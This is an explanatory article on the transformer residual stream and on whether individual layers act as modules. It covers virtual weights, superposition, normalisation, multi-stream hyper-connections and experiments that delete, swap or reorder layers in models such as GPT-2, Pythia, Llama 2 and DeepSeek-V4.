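# The residual stream as a shared channel, and why transformer layers are not modules

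## What is the residual stream, and what does a layer do to it?

Most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each piece of text. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since all layers share it, layer 40 can use what layer 12 added as directly as layer 13 can. That makes it unclear whether a layer is a part with its own job, which an engineer could study, repair or replace separately, or only a stage that makes many unrelated changes to the residual stream.

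The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and said they understood little beyond these. Later work has applied the picture more widely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by its internal computations), start from the same equations and credit them to the 2021 paper. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in models, describes the field as having "coalesced" around this reading of the architecture.

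### Tokens, heads and MLPs

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix that holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. That vector is the first value of the token's residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the vector has 768 numbers; in large models it can have tens of thousands. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

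Each layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head compares the stream there with the streams at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of them. Only heads move information between tokens' streams. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's query and key matrices determine which positions it copies from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies and where in the receiving vector the copy goes.

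The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest one turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights hold what the neuron adds when the pattern is there.

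### The running sum

Write x(l) for the stream at one token position after l layers, so that x(0) is the embedding. Write a(l) for what the heads of layer l add there and m(l) for what its MLP adds. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the next layer does this:

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l+1) + m(l+1)

The heads compute a(l+1) from x(l) and from the streams at earlier positions. The MLP comes second, so it computes m(l+1) from x(l) + a(l+1), which already contains what the heads have just added. (Some models run the two sublayers side by side, and then both start from x(l).) Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives

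x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. This sum can be split further, because an attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. The unembedding is linear, so the logit of each candidate next token is also a sum, with one direct contribution from each component.

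This sum records what each component added on one particular run. It doesn't show what the later components would have added if an earlier one had been missing, because every term depends on the terms before it. For example, a(6) is a function of x(5), which includes everything that layers 1 to 5 wrote.

### Reading, writing and virtual weights

A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix R. It writes by multiplying its internal result by a matrix W and adding the product to the stream. Both steps are linear, so if an early component with internal result u adds Wu to the stream x, a later component reads R(x + Wu), which equals Rx + RWu. The product RW therefore acts as a set of direct connections from the early component to the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The virtual weight between two neurons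 is a single number, the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second neuron's input vector. If it is zero, the first neuron has no direct effect on the second, however strongly it fires.

A well-known example of layers working together is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". A head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token into each token's stream. A later head uses that information in its keys to find the position whose preceding token matches the current one, then copies the token at that position. Both heads are needed, and in toy models induction heads appeared only when there were at least two attention layers. Someone who looked at the later head alone would see where it attends but couldn't explain how it found that position.

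Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed this kind of coupling for every pair of writer and reader in seven models. The score is C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For a randomly oriented pair, the expected value of C² is exactly one over the width of the stream, so the chance level for C is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Between 70 and 89% of head pairs scored far from chance, some above it and others below, and heads communicated across many layers as well as with near neighbours. To test the scores, Wang disabled one group of heads chosen from their couplings alone, without running any text through the model. The model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy from context. However, the map shows only which channels the weights permit, not what the model sends through them. A large virtual weight can even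 be pure noise, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found in a one-layer network.

### More features than dimensions

The residual stream can keep many messages separate because each head works internally with perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions, a small slice of the stream. Two heads can write to slices that don't overlap, so that neither affects the components reading from the other's slice. Whatever a component writes into a slice stays there until another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in certain neurons whose output vectors pointed nearly opposite to their input vectors, so that they would remove the information that activated them. They noted that these neurons might delete information only under some conditions.

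The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give the same model. So researchers look for information along directions. They usually treat a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction with a strength, which is the dot product of the stream with that direction. Barez and colleagues report good support for the weak version of this hypothesis, that only some concepts have such a direction, and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, that every concept does. A feature's direction may also shift from layer to layer.

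Space on the stream is scarce. With four neurons per dimension in every layer, the stream halfway through a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons writing to it as it has dimensions, and as many again in later layers that will read from it. The usual explanation for how models cope is superposition, in which they store more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.036 in size, so a feature of strength 1 disturbs the reading of another by roughly that much. This is harmless, but a hundred such features at once would disturb the reading by about 0.36, which is enough to cause errors. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored features are active at any one time. It too remains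 a hypothesis for large models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

### Normalisation and wider streams

In the pre-norm design, which modern models use, each sublayer normalises a copy of the stream and works from that copy, leaving the stream itself unscaled. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and others adopted, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average of the squared numbers.

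Subtracting the mean is linear, and one can fold the learned multipliers and shifts into the neighbouring matrices, so these steps don't change the picture. The division does, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. A component that writes into one slice of the stream therefore changes, if only slightly, the scale at which every later component reads every other slice. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also notes that in pre-norm models the stream grows with depth while each write enters with the same weight, so any single layer's share of the stream shrinks.

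Some recent models depart further from plain addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both describe models that use manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a scheme from *mHC* (2025). Motif 3 keeps four parallel streams per token. A layer reads a weighted blend of the four and writes its output back to each with a separate weight, while a matrix mixes the streams. The matrix has nonnegative entries, and each row and column sums to one, so mixing can move content between streams without changing their total, which remains a running sum of weighted writes. But later layers read a blend of the streams, so how a write reaches them depends on the mixing in between. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't carry over directly.

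### An example in four dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream has four axes and, to keep the arithmetic simple, there is only one token and no normalisation. The embedding puts a 2 on axis 1. Layer 1 copies axis 1 to axis 2. Layer 2 also reads axis 1 and writes half its value to axis 3. Layer 3 reads axis 2 and copies it to axis 4, which the unembedding will use. Layer 4 reads axis 2 and writes the negative of its value back to axis 2.

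| Step | Reads | Adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1 | 2, on axis 1 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Layer 2 | 2, on axis 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| Layer 3 | 2, on axis 2 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 1, 2) |
| Layer 4 | 2, on axis 2 | (0, −2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 2) |

The virtual weight from layer 1 to layer 3 is 1, and from layer 2 to layer 3 it is 0. Layer 3 therefore still reads 2 if we delete layer 2, but reads 0 if we delete layer 1.

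Deleting layer 1 also changes what later layers write. With nothing on axis 2, layer 3 writes nothing and layer 4 has nothing to erase, so the final stream is (2, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting layer 1's term from the original final sum would instead give (2, −2, 1, 2), a vector that never occurs in the model without layer 1. It still includes layer 3's copy of the number that was on axis 2 and layer 4's erasure of that number.

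Two changes make the example more like a real network. First, suppose layer 2's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with axis 2. Layer 3 then reads 2.1, and deleting layer 2 removes the 0.1, which is superposition on a small scale. Second, suppose instead that layers 1 and 2 write as in the table, but layer 3 reads through RMSNorm. The stream before layer 3, (2, 2, 1, 0), has a root mean square of 1.5, so layer 3 reads 2/1.5, or 1.33. Without layer 2, the root mean square is 1.41 and layer 3 reads 1.41. Removing layer 2 therefore raises the reading on axis 2 by 6%, even though layer 2 wrote nothing there. If layer 2 had written 4 on axis 3 instead of 1, layer 3 would have read only 0.82, and removing layer 2 would have raised the reading by almost three quarters.

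### Ways to intervene

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, to see what changes. If layer 1 wrote 2 on nearly every input, replacing its output with the average would barely change layer 3's reading, and the experimenter might conclude that layer 1 did nothing. Zero ablation would eliminate the reading. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by the share of the model's performance that ablating it destroys, and recommend comparing that share with the result of ablating random components of the same size. In a model with 781 million parameters and four parallel streams, Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at a given layer, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and then restored one of the two from a saved run. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 67% of the shift on average,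 and restoring the other undid 82%, although the two held fairly similar representations.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. When we run the toy model a second time with a 5 in the embedding, layer 1 writes 5. Copying that output into the first run makes layer 3 read 5, while axis 1 still holds 2. If this changes the final answer, layer 1's output carried the difference between the two inputs.

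Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs. In the example, adding 1 on axis 2 just before layer 3 makes layer 3 read 3 and raises the output on axis 4 to match. Adding the same vector just after layer 3 has no effect, because layer 4 erases it before anything else can read it.

A weight edit permanently changes chosen parameters, so it affects every later input. Halving layer 1's output matrix makes layer 3, layer 4 and anything else that reads axis 2 read 1 instead of 2. Halving layer 3's input matrix also makes layer 3 read 1, but leaves the stream it reads from unchanged.

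## What would a layer have to be like to count as a module?

A car battery is a module in the ordinary sense of the word. It connects to the car through two terminals, it supplies about 12 volts whether or not the radio is on, and a mechanic can replace it without touching the engine. A transformer layer would be a module if it met three similar conditions:

1. It has a private interface: only certain other parts can send it input or use its output.
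2. It has a stable function: one can say what it does in a way that stays true whatever the other parts are doing.
3. It is separately modifiable: one can change it, and the other parts go on doing their own jobs.

### Where the conditions come from

A private interface is close to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called informational encapsulation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). An encapsulated system can use only a restricted part of the information in the mind. One of his examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so their knowledge evidently doesn't reach the system that judges length.

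In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described systems whose parts have a nearly stable function, and called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. For example, heat spreads quickly within an office but slowly through the wall to the next one, so for a few hours one can predict the temperatures in one office knowing almost nothing about the office next door. Over days, the neighbouring offices matter, but only through their overall temperature.

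Separate modifiability comes from Daniel Hausman and James Woodward's *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999). They described a causal system by a set of equations, one for each mechanism, and called the system modular if one could disrupt any equation while the others still held.

These accounts can disagree about the same system. Fodor restricted only the information that enters a module, so a visual system can be encapsulated even if everything else in the mind relies on its output. Simon counted strong influence in either direction against a part's independence. Hausman and Woodward allowed influence of any strength, because their condition concerns mechanisms and lets the variables' values change.

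Every layer of every neural network meets Hausman and Woodward's condition if we take it literally, and so does every line of a computer program. If we overwrite the weights of layer 12, layer 13 keeps its own weights and still computes the same function of its input. The condition is informative only when we apply it to the job a layer is supposed to do. Suppose someone has described layer 13 as the layer that finds the subject of a verb. If layer 13 no longer finds subjects after we change layer 12, the description was true only of the two layers together.

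### Why the modular reading is attractive

Diagrams usually show a transformer as a stack of identical boxes, with an arrow from each box to the next. The line that carries the residual stream past the boxes looks like a minor detail, if the diagram includes it at all.

Vision networks provided some evidence for this picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) looked for the image patches that most strongly activated units in each layer of an image classifier. They found corners and simple combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures in layer 3, parts such as dogs' faces in layer 4 and whole objects in layer 5. The network had no skip connections, so each layer received only the previous layer's output.

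The best-known evidence from language concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Older language software ran as a pipeline: one program labelled the parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the people they referred to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) trained small classifiers, called probes, on BERT's internal vectors and measured how much each additional layer improved the probes' performance on each of these tasks. On average, the tasks became solvable in the same order as in the pipeline.

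This regularity is real but weaker than the title suggests, because it holds for averages over many sentences. On single sentences, Tenney and colleagues often saw the probes' predictions for an early task change after those for a later task had settled. For example, they first labeled "Toronto" as a place and then, once the context was clear, as a sports team. Information about meaning was also spread over more layers than information about grammar. And a probe shows only that the vectors at some depth contain the information, not that the rest of the network uses it. Some tasks need the results of others, so we should expect a rough order even in a network where all the layers work on one shared vector.

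Claims that particular layers store facts, or that a few "safety layers" make a model refuse harmful requests, rely on the same picture of layers as separate parts with their own jobs.

### The argument from the shared stream

The case against this picture has three premises.

All layers share one interface by construction. Every layer reads the same vector, and the architecture does not reserve any direction of the stream for a particular pair of layers.

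What a layer writes remains available to every later layer unless a later component erases it or later writes drown it out. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) gives the second problem as a reason for changing the residual path.

A layer's effect on the output therefore depends on what earlier layers wrote and what later layers read. Suppose layer 3 in the four-axis example above read axis 3 instead of axis 2. Layer 1 would have the same weights and write the same 2, but it would no longer affect axis 4, which would now receive a 1 from layer 2's write. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying layer 1 alone.

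A layer therefore has no private interface, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that it has a stable function or can be modified separately. Training could still produce a layer that uses a slice of the stream that other layers don't use. Wang's coupling scores were well above chance for some pairs of heads and well below it for others, which suggests that trained models do keep some channels separate, though the extent has to be determined by experiment.

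### Doesn't every layer depend on its input?

A calculator's square-root key gives different results for different numbers, but it still has a stable function. Someone who thinks layers are modules could say the same about layer 13, because its weights are fixed and only its input varies.

This is true, so depending on its input doesn't by itself stop a layer from being a module. The problem is that a layer's input includes everything that other layers wrote for other purposes, whereas the square-root key receives one number, and the state of the other keys doesn't change how that number arrives. The four-axis example showed that, with normalisation, removing layer 2 can raise layer 3's reading of an axis that layer 2 never wrote to. The increase was 6% or almost three quarters, depending on the size of layer 2's write.

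Those two numbers also show why Simon's standard, which is a matter of degree, is useful here. We could call the network nearly decomposable and treat its layers as modules for most purposes if changes elsewhere usually moved a layer's relevant inputs by 6%, but not if they usually moved them by three quarters.

### Isn't a transformer still a chain of functions?

A more serious objection is that layers still run one after another, even though they share a stream. Let X(l) be the streams at all token positions after l layers. Each layer computes the next X from the current one alone, so everything after layer l depends on the earlier layers only through X(l). This makes the boundary after layer l a complete cut. If we copy X(l) from run A into run B, run B finishes exactly as run A did, regardless of what its own first l layers computed.

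The cut has to include the stream at every position, not just the final token, because heads in later layers also read the streams at earlier tokens. The cut also holds for only one forward pass. When the model generates more text, each new token also passes through layers 1 to l, where the heads read what run B stored for the earlier tokens.

So the objection is correct about boundaries, but that doesn't make a layer a module, because a layer's own output is only part of what the next layer receives. What layers 1 to 12 wrote reaches layer 14 both through layer 13 and around it, so we can't work out what layer 14 will do from only what layer 13 added.

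Even if "layer 13" means the whole step, including the copy that it carries forward, it is hardly a separate part, because it passes on the output of earlier layers and adds something to it. The complete state between two steps determines what happens next in any process that runs step by step. A snapshot of a computer's memory, for example, determines what the program will do next, but that doesn't make each instruction a module.

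The boundary does divide the network cleanly in two. We could replace the first 12 layers with anything else that produced the same X(12), and the remaining layers would work as before. But the interface between the two halves, though well defined, is the entire state of the model.

### Three architectures

If the argument is right, its conclusion should change when the wiring changes.

| Architecture | What a layer takes as input | Which layers can use its output directly |
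|---|---|---|
| Chain without skip connections | The previous layer's output | The next layer |
| Standard transformer | The whole stream | Every later layer |
| Hyper-connections | A weighted blend of several streams | Every later layer whose blend includes what it wrote |

In a chain without skip connections, such as the image classifier of 2014, each layer's output is the whole state, so it is also the interface to the next layer. If layer 40 uses something that layer 12 computed, all 27 layers in between have to pass it on. Each interface is as private as it can be, because only one layer writes to it and only one reads from it.

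That still doesn't make the layers modules, because layer 13 was trained on layer 12's particular encoding. If we retrained layer 12 to output the same information in rotated coordinates, layer 13 would process it incorrectly. If we deleted layer 12, layer 13 would receive layer 11's output, which has a form it was never trained on. In a transformer, by contrast, deleting a layer removes one term from a sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, at least until later layers compute different outputs as a result. The shared stream thus rules out a private interface between layers, but it may make layers easier to remove.

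Hyper-connections are the interesting case, because several streams could in principle give layers private lines again. For n streams, a sublayer updates stream s as follows:

x_s(new) = Σ_r A_sr x_r + q_s · f(Σ_r p_r x_r)

Here f is the sublayer's computation, p and q are the reading and writing weights, and A is the mixing matrix. The model computes p, q and A separately for each token. Suppose layers 5 and 9 put all their reading and writing weight on stream 2, no other layer used stream 2, and A left each stream unchanged. Stream 2 would be a private channel between those two layers.

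The streams could separate only so far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GHC* that each sublayer still reads a single blend of the streams and writes scaled copies of a single output. Two heads in the same layer therefore get the same blend even if they do unrelated jobs. Li and colleagues propose giving each group of heads or MLP channels its own blend. The Qwen Team tested a simpler scheme in which each block wrote to only one of four streams, taking turns by depth. Only a quarter of the blocks then wrote to any given stream, but every block still read all four.

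### Do trained models keep their streams apart?

In small models, the layers mostly use one stream. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained four-stream models with 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters. All four streams begin as identical copies of the embedding. In the smaller model, one stream soon supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote, while the mixing matrices stayed close to the identity after the earliest layers.

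Alimaskina and colleagues located features by training crosscoders, which describe the contents of all four streams at a given layer with a single list of features. Each feature has a vector in every stream, and they assigned it to the stream where that vector was longest. Most features fell in one stream in the earliest layers and in a different one from layer 4 onward. This measure may partly reflect activation size, since describing a stream with larger activations requires longer vectors, and the dominant stream had the largest activations. But the same stream was also dominant according to the reading and writing weights.

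A feedback loop probably causes the imbalance. A stream that receives slightly more early in the network grows larger, contributes more to what later layers read, and receives more in return. The imbalance appeared with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams, but was milder with 16. When Alimaskina and colleagues gave the streams slightly different learned scalings at the start, the imbalance in size shrank and the models predicted text better. Without that change, a collapsed model behaves much like a standard transformer, and the argument from the shared stream applies to it almost unchanged.

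The collapse doesn't occur in at least one large model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. They measured the effective number of streams at each sublayer as one divided by the sum of the squared weight shares. A sublayer that puts 70% of its weight on one stream and 10% on each of the others scores 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the favoured stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 were the main source at 36 of the 42 in the second half.

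Zhao and colleagues then changed the routing in the trained model and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error.

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Read from, or write to, only the three most heavily weighted streams | 2.4–2.7% |
| Read from, or write to, only the two most heavily weighted streams | 12–14% |
| No mixing between streams in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
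| No mixing between streams in layers 0–21 | 41% |

An effective number of about two doesn't mean two streams are enough. Restricting writes to two streams cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 96% to 58%, though its scores on five other tests changed by less than 1.3 points.

In the second half of this model, the streams run almost separately along the residual path. This is the closest thing to a private channel in any of these results, but it spans some twenty layers, many of which read and write the same streams, so no single layer has a channel to itself. Separate streams also don't need to hold separate information. When Peng and colleagues zeroed pairs of streams in their smaller model, restoring one of the two was always enough to recover a good part of what the model had lost.

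Researchers can deliberately train streams to differ. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained search models to match queries to documents both by exact words and by meaning, and gave each objective its own half of the streams. The average retrieval score of the smaller two-stream model rose from 0.431 to 0.449. But the two halves became clearly different only in the last layers, and even there the MLPs increasingly read from the word-matching streams and wrote to the meaning streams. When both objectives used all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar throughout.

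### Which current models have several streams?

Several large open-weight models released in 2026 have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four, and so does the later V4.1-Flash, according to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka. Tencent's 770-billion-parameter Hy4 Preview also has four, and uses identity hyper-connections, which leave out the mixing between streams. The Qwen Team dropped the mixing from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as well, after finding that it added little once reading and writing were flexible enough. That model has four streams and sets a separate reading weight for every coordinate in each one.

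According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead uses Attention Residuals, in which learned weights select and combine the outputs of earlier depths. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such details about ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders can't tell how common these designs are among closed models.

These designs also change what a complete cut has to contain. With Attention Residuals, the cut must include every earlier output that a later layer can still select. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each sublayer computes the reading weights for the next one, so the cut has to include those weights along with the four streams. In Hy4 Preview, later layers reuse an earlier layer's choice of which tokens to attend to, and that choice doesn't travel through the streams. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, the identity of the input token determines which part of the MLP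 processes it, so a cut there has to include the input tokens. If an experimenter copied only the streams from one run into another, the second run could still finish differently from the first.

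## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Removing any one layer should ruin a network whose layers form a chain, but should do less damage if the layers add to a shared stream. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested this on image classifiers a year before the first transformer.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) took a trained network of 110 layers, arranged in 54 units with a skip connection around each, and deleted one unit at a time without retraining. For nearly every unit, the error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, didn't noticeably change. Deleting one of the few units that reduce the image's resolution raised the error rate, but only modestly. They also deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, and removing any one layer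 reduced its accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. Each unit adds its result to what it received, so a signal can pass through the unit or go around it. For two units f1 and f2, the output is

x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x))

and a signal has four paths: around both units, through either one, or through both. With 54 units there are 2^54 paths. Deleting one unit closes half of them, whereas VGG has only one path and any deletion breaks it. Deleting ten units leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error rate was still only around 20%. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more units, and also as they swapped more pairs of units. A group of separately trained networks that vote on the answer loses accuracy in the same gradual way when members drop out.

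The paths aren't independent, though. The second unit receives the sum x + f1(x), and because f2 is nonlinear, its output isn't the sum of what it would produce from each part alone. Every unit also lies on half of the paths, so if harm depended only on the number of paths lost, every deletion would do equal harm. In fact, deleting a unit that reduces resolution does more harm than deleting other units, and the difference is far larger for the first layer of a language model.

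### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues ran similar tests on language models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). The paper's 2025 revision covers five model families, including Microsoft's Phi, but its main deletion and swapping results come from four GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open research models. These eight models have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which was already small in 2024.

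Lad and colleagues either deleted a layer, by setting everything it writes to zero, or swapped two adjacent layers, by running layer l+1 before layer l. They then ran the altered models on text from a corpus of a million tokens and checked how often the most likely next token stayed the same. When the altered layers were away from the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions. The test is harsher for smaller models, since one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 small but only a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL.

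Deleting or swapping the first layer made every model's predictions close to random, spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer in effect completes the embedding, so without it all later layers receive a kind of vector they never received in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

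In the middle, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one. A little algebra shows why this is informative. Let f and g be what two neighbouring layers write. In the normal order, the stream after both is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). After a swap it is x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). The difference between the two is

[g(x + f(x)) − g(x)] − [f(x + g(x)) − f(x)]

Each bracket measures how much one layer's write depends on the other's. If neither depends on the other, swapping the layers changes nothing, but deleting f still loses f(x). Swapping is therefore a fairly direct test of the kind of independence Simon described, and neighbouring middle layers in these models have a good deal of it.

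### Rearranging the whole middle of a model

Swapping adjacent layers might do little harm simply because they are at almost the same depth. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly using the 32-layer version of Llama 2 and the 24-layer BERT-Large. In the main experiments, they left Llama 2's weights unchanged. BERT's standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which gave it some chance to adapt to the changes, so they also tested it with its weights frozen.

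Each experiment left the first and last few layers unchanged and altered a stretch of layers in the middle, ranging from a few layers to almost the whole network. Llama 2's score was the median of its results on five benchmarks, each scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the unmodified model's performance.

| Change to the middle layers of Llama 2 | Rank (1 = least harmful) |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the results, feed the average back in, three passes in total | 1 |
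| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results, one pass | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each one with a copy of the central layer | 6 |

Running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them. So a layer still adds something useful when it reads the stream at a depth it wasn't trained for, which would be very unlikely unless the middle layers represented information in much the same way. Sun and colleagues also found that the streams at different middle depths point in similar directions. This is weaker evidence, because each layer only adds to the stream and nearby depths would share most of their content anyway.

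The middle layers seem to share a representation but do different things with it. When they were replaced with copies of one middle layer (bottom row), scores soon fell to the level of guessing. The replacement would have changed little if the layers were interchangeable.

Replacing layers with copies of another layer hurts performance more than skipping them. Both changes remove the same layers' work, so the extra damage must come from the copies, and the size of the drop doesn't measure how different the layers' jobs are. If a layer adds a certain vector every time it runs, repeating the layer adds that vector over and over, until it dominates the stream and normalisation shrinks everything else that later layers read. Consistent with this, the stream drifted further from its usual states with each repetition and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers, whereas skipping preserved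 the normal pattern.

The result in the top row also has two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues compare layers to painters sharing a canvas, where the painter who adds wheels can't start until someone has painted a car. Similarly, some layers would lack the input they need on the first pass but have it on later ones. But averaging alone might produce the same result. If ten layers run side by side and their results are averaged, each layer's write enters the stream at a tenth of its normal size, so it takes about ten passes to add the full amount. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as it would if this dilution were the cause.

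Sun and colleagues found that skipping the same share of layers had much the same effect in Llama 2 models with 40 and 80 layers. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama 2. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order, so tolerance to these changes varies between models of similar size.

### Arithmetic depends on order

Running the layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on most benchmarks but steeply on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Nearly all the changes hurt abstract and mathematical reasoning the most and had less effect on tests of common sense.

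For example, one question asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes. The normal model multiplied each price by three, got $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and added them up to $243. With some of its middle layers run in parallel, the model set up the same multiplications but made arithmetic errors, getting $50.50, $70.50 and $142 and giving a total of $192.50.

Multiplying 42 by 3 presumably takes several steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Recognising that a question calls for multiplication may need only several loosely related hints, which different layers could add in any order. Sun and colleagues offer a similar interpretation. It suggests that the layers' independence varies with the task, so a single figure for the whole network can mislead.

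### Four stages of inference

Although no single middle layer seems indispensable, depth clearly matters. Lad and colleagues propose that a model goes through four stages.

In the first stage, which Lad and colleagues call detokenization, early layers combine the pieces of words and names. Heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in a Pythia model moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece. In the second stage, feature engineering, the layers build information about meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word like "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and the probes did best in the middle layers. Yet the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream partway through the model, still gave very uncertain predictions at that depth.

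In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many components jointly turn this information into a prediction. The researchers found that neurons whose output weights strongly favour particular tokens become more common from about the midpoint of the model and peak at about 85% of its depth. When they used some of these neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", groups of neurons did better than any single one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the MLPs write larger vectors.

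This is the best case for a division of labour by depth, because several measurements change at similar depths in several model families. But the division is between long stretches of layers. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in more than one stage, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They also didn't determine why the models differ. They call the scheme a hypothesis in the abstract of the version published in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

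The probes and neuron counts don't show that removing the stretch of layers assigned to a particular task would make the model fail at that task. Deleting the first layer makes the model fail at everything, so we learn little from it about what that layer specifically does.

### What do the later layers contribute?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looks more closely at how layers affect one another. Its main model is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (2024), and most of the results come from ten GSM8K problems.

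They first compared the length of what each layer writes with the length of the stream it writes to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the writes tended to point against the stream, which suggests that layers were erasing earlier content. In the second half, the writes tended to point along the stream.

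They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how far the write of every later layer changed:

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is what the later layer normally writes, and c′ is what it writes when the earlier layer is skipped. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the model's output about as much. The late layers are therefore necessary, but they don't rely much on one another.

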